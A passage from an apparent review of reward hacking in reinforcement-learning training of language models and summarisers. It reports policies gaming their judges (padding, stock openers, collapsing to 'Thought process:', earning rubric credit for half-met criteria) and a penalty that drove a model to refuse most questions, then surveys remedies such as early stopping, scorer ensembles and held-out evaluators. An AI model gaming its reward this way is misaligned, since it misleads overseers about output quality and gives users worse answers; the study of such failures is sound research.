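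So a method that learns only from pairs was safer here than unrestrained reinforcement learning, but not clearly safer than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Each row is a single run, and DPO has a reference model that BRIO's loss lacks, so this is only indirect evidence about ranking losses.

### Recent writers that exploited their judges

Summarisers would probably learn the same shortcut. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) found that summaries made of extracted sentences scored highest for faithfulness on a checker from the same family, while rewritten summaries scored highest on ROUGE-L.

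Early exploits were easy to spot because they were unreadable. Gehrmann credits the move from word-overlap metrics to semantic ones with greatly reducing this kind of reward hacking. Newer exploits often read well. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning to write very long texts learned stock openings such as "Early morning...", repeated itself in different words, and earned higher rewards for sophisticated-sounding words.

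Some failures are still obvious. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a training run on reasoning tasks in which the policy collapsed to writing only openers such as "Thought process:". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept rewarding these even though it had a reference solution to compare them with.

The most detailed case comes from the data company Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a checklist of weighted criteria, and a language model decided which ones the answer met. FineSurE's completeness score works similarly, with key facts as the checklist.

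Three stronger models that took no part in training checked the criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the previous checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge had given credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied a claim, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. A judge that matches summaries to key facts could make any of these mistakes.

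A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem. The shares stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. But the checklist could also be exploited. When the three outside models used it, they preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On 7-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, while conciseness had fallen by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

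About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated or misleading. Training a summariser on key facts alone would reward inclusion in the same way.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* reports a better result. Two of the researchers read 200 of the trained models' summaries and found no excessive repetition of topic words, which they partly credit to a length penalty. But repeating keywords is only one possible way to exploit the reward, and copying or vague coverage would be harder to see.

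### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls, but the training score doesn't indicate when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini runs, the training score was still rising near the end. But the medical model's score on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

One proposed signal needs no outside judge. The trainer puts the checklist in the policy's prompt, samples ten answers and measures how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the checklist. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write without the checklist what it would write with it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the outside models' scores.

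For DPO and IPO, Shi and colleagues suggest watching the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability among them. This entropy rose at first and often began to fall at about the time quality did. With the hinge loss, it never fell. The warning sign was a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random. A trainer who uses a ranking loss may therefore need to watch the combined probability instead.

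The amount of data used to train the scorer also affects how far training against it can safely go. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm itself, so ten times as much data justifies adding only about 2.3 to the budget. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of existing samples, but didn't train any policies.

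### Several scorers, and different questions

Several scorers are harder to exploit than one, especially if the trainer uses their lowest score. Suppose three scorers give one summary 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Using the lowest score favours the second summary, even though the first has the higher average. The first summary's two high scores may come from a flaw that those scorers share.

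According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier experiments found that such cautious scoring can substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly when some labels are wrong, but doesn't eliminate it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that all the scorers may make the same errors on unfamiliar text. Ye and colleagues applied a version of cautious scoring to pairs, keeping only those on which two factuality metrics agreed.

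An evaluator held out of training can reveal exploitation that the training score doesn't show. It needs different criteria as well as a different model, because in Scale AI's results the three outside models reached opposite verdicts depending on whether they used the training checklist. GPT-3.5 similarly rated a summariser trained on GPT-4's rankings higher than crowd workers did.

Automatic evaluators may not be good enough to train summarisers on. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), no type of summary metric, including LLM judges, did substantively better than chance at matching readers' choices between summaries, so some human ratings are still necessary.

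### Penalties and anchors

Length is the easiest exploit to measure, so many trainers penalise it. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. They also found that the smallest model's implicit reward followed length most closely, so weaker models may rely more on simple cues.

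Penalising one exploit can encourage another. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, the copying penalty cut copying to 11.8%, but the model then refused most questions. Many of its remaining sentences contained so little information that the question alone supported them. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled.

An imitation loss on the preferred outputs is another possible anchor. Shi and colleagues added one to DPO at four strengths. Quality barely changed when the loss had little effect on the probability of the preferred outputs, and too strong a loss could push that probability above the level that gave the best quality.

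Pham and colleagues had more success with a method that scores each sentence separately and gives no credit to sentences that are copied, unsupported or so empty that the question alone supports them. Across four models and five datasets, the share of unsupported sentences among those the model wrote itself fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. People who checked one model's answers found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. In 75 paired comparisons, they preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, with the rest tied, though that difference could be chance. However, because the method gives no credit for declining to answer, the models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer.
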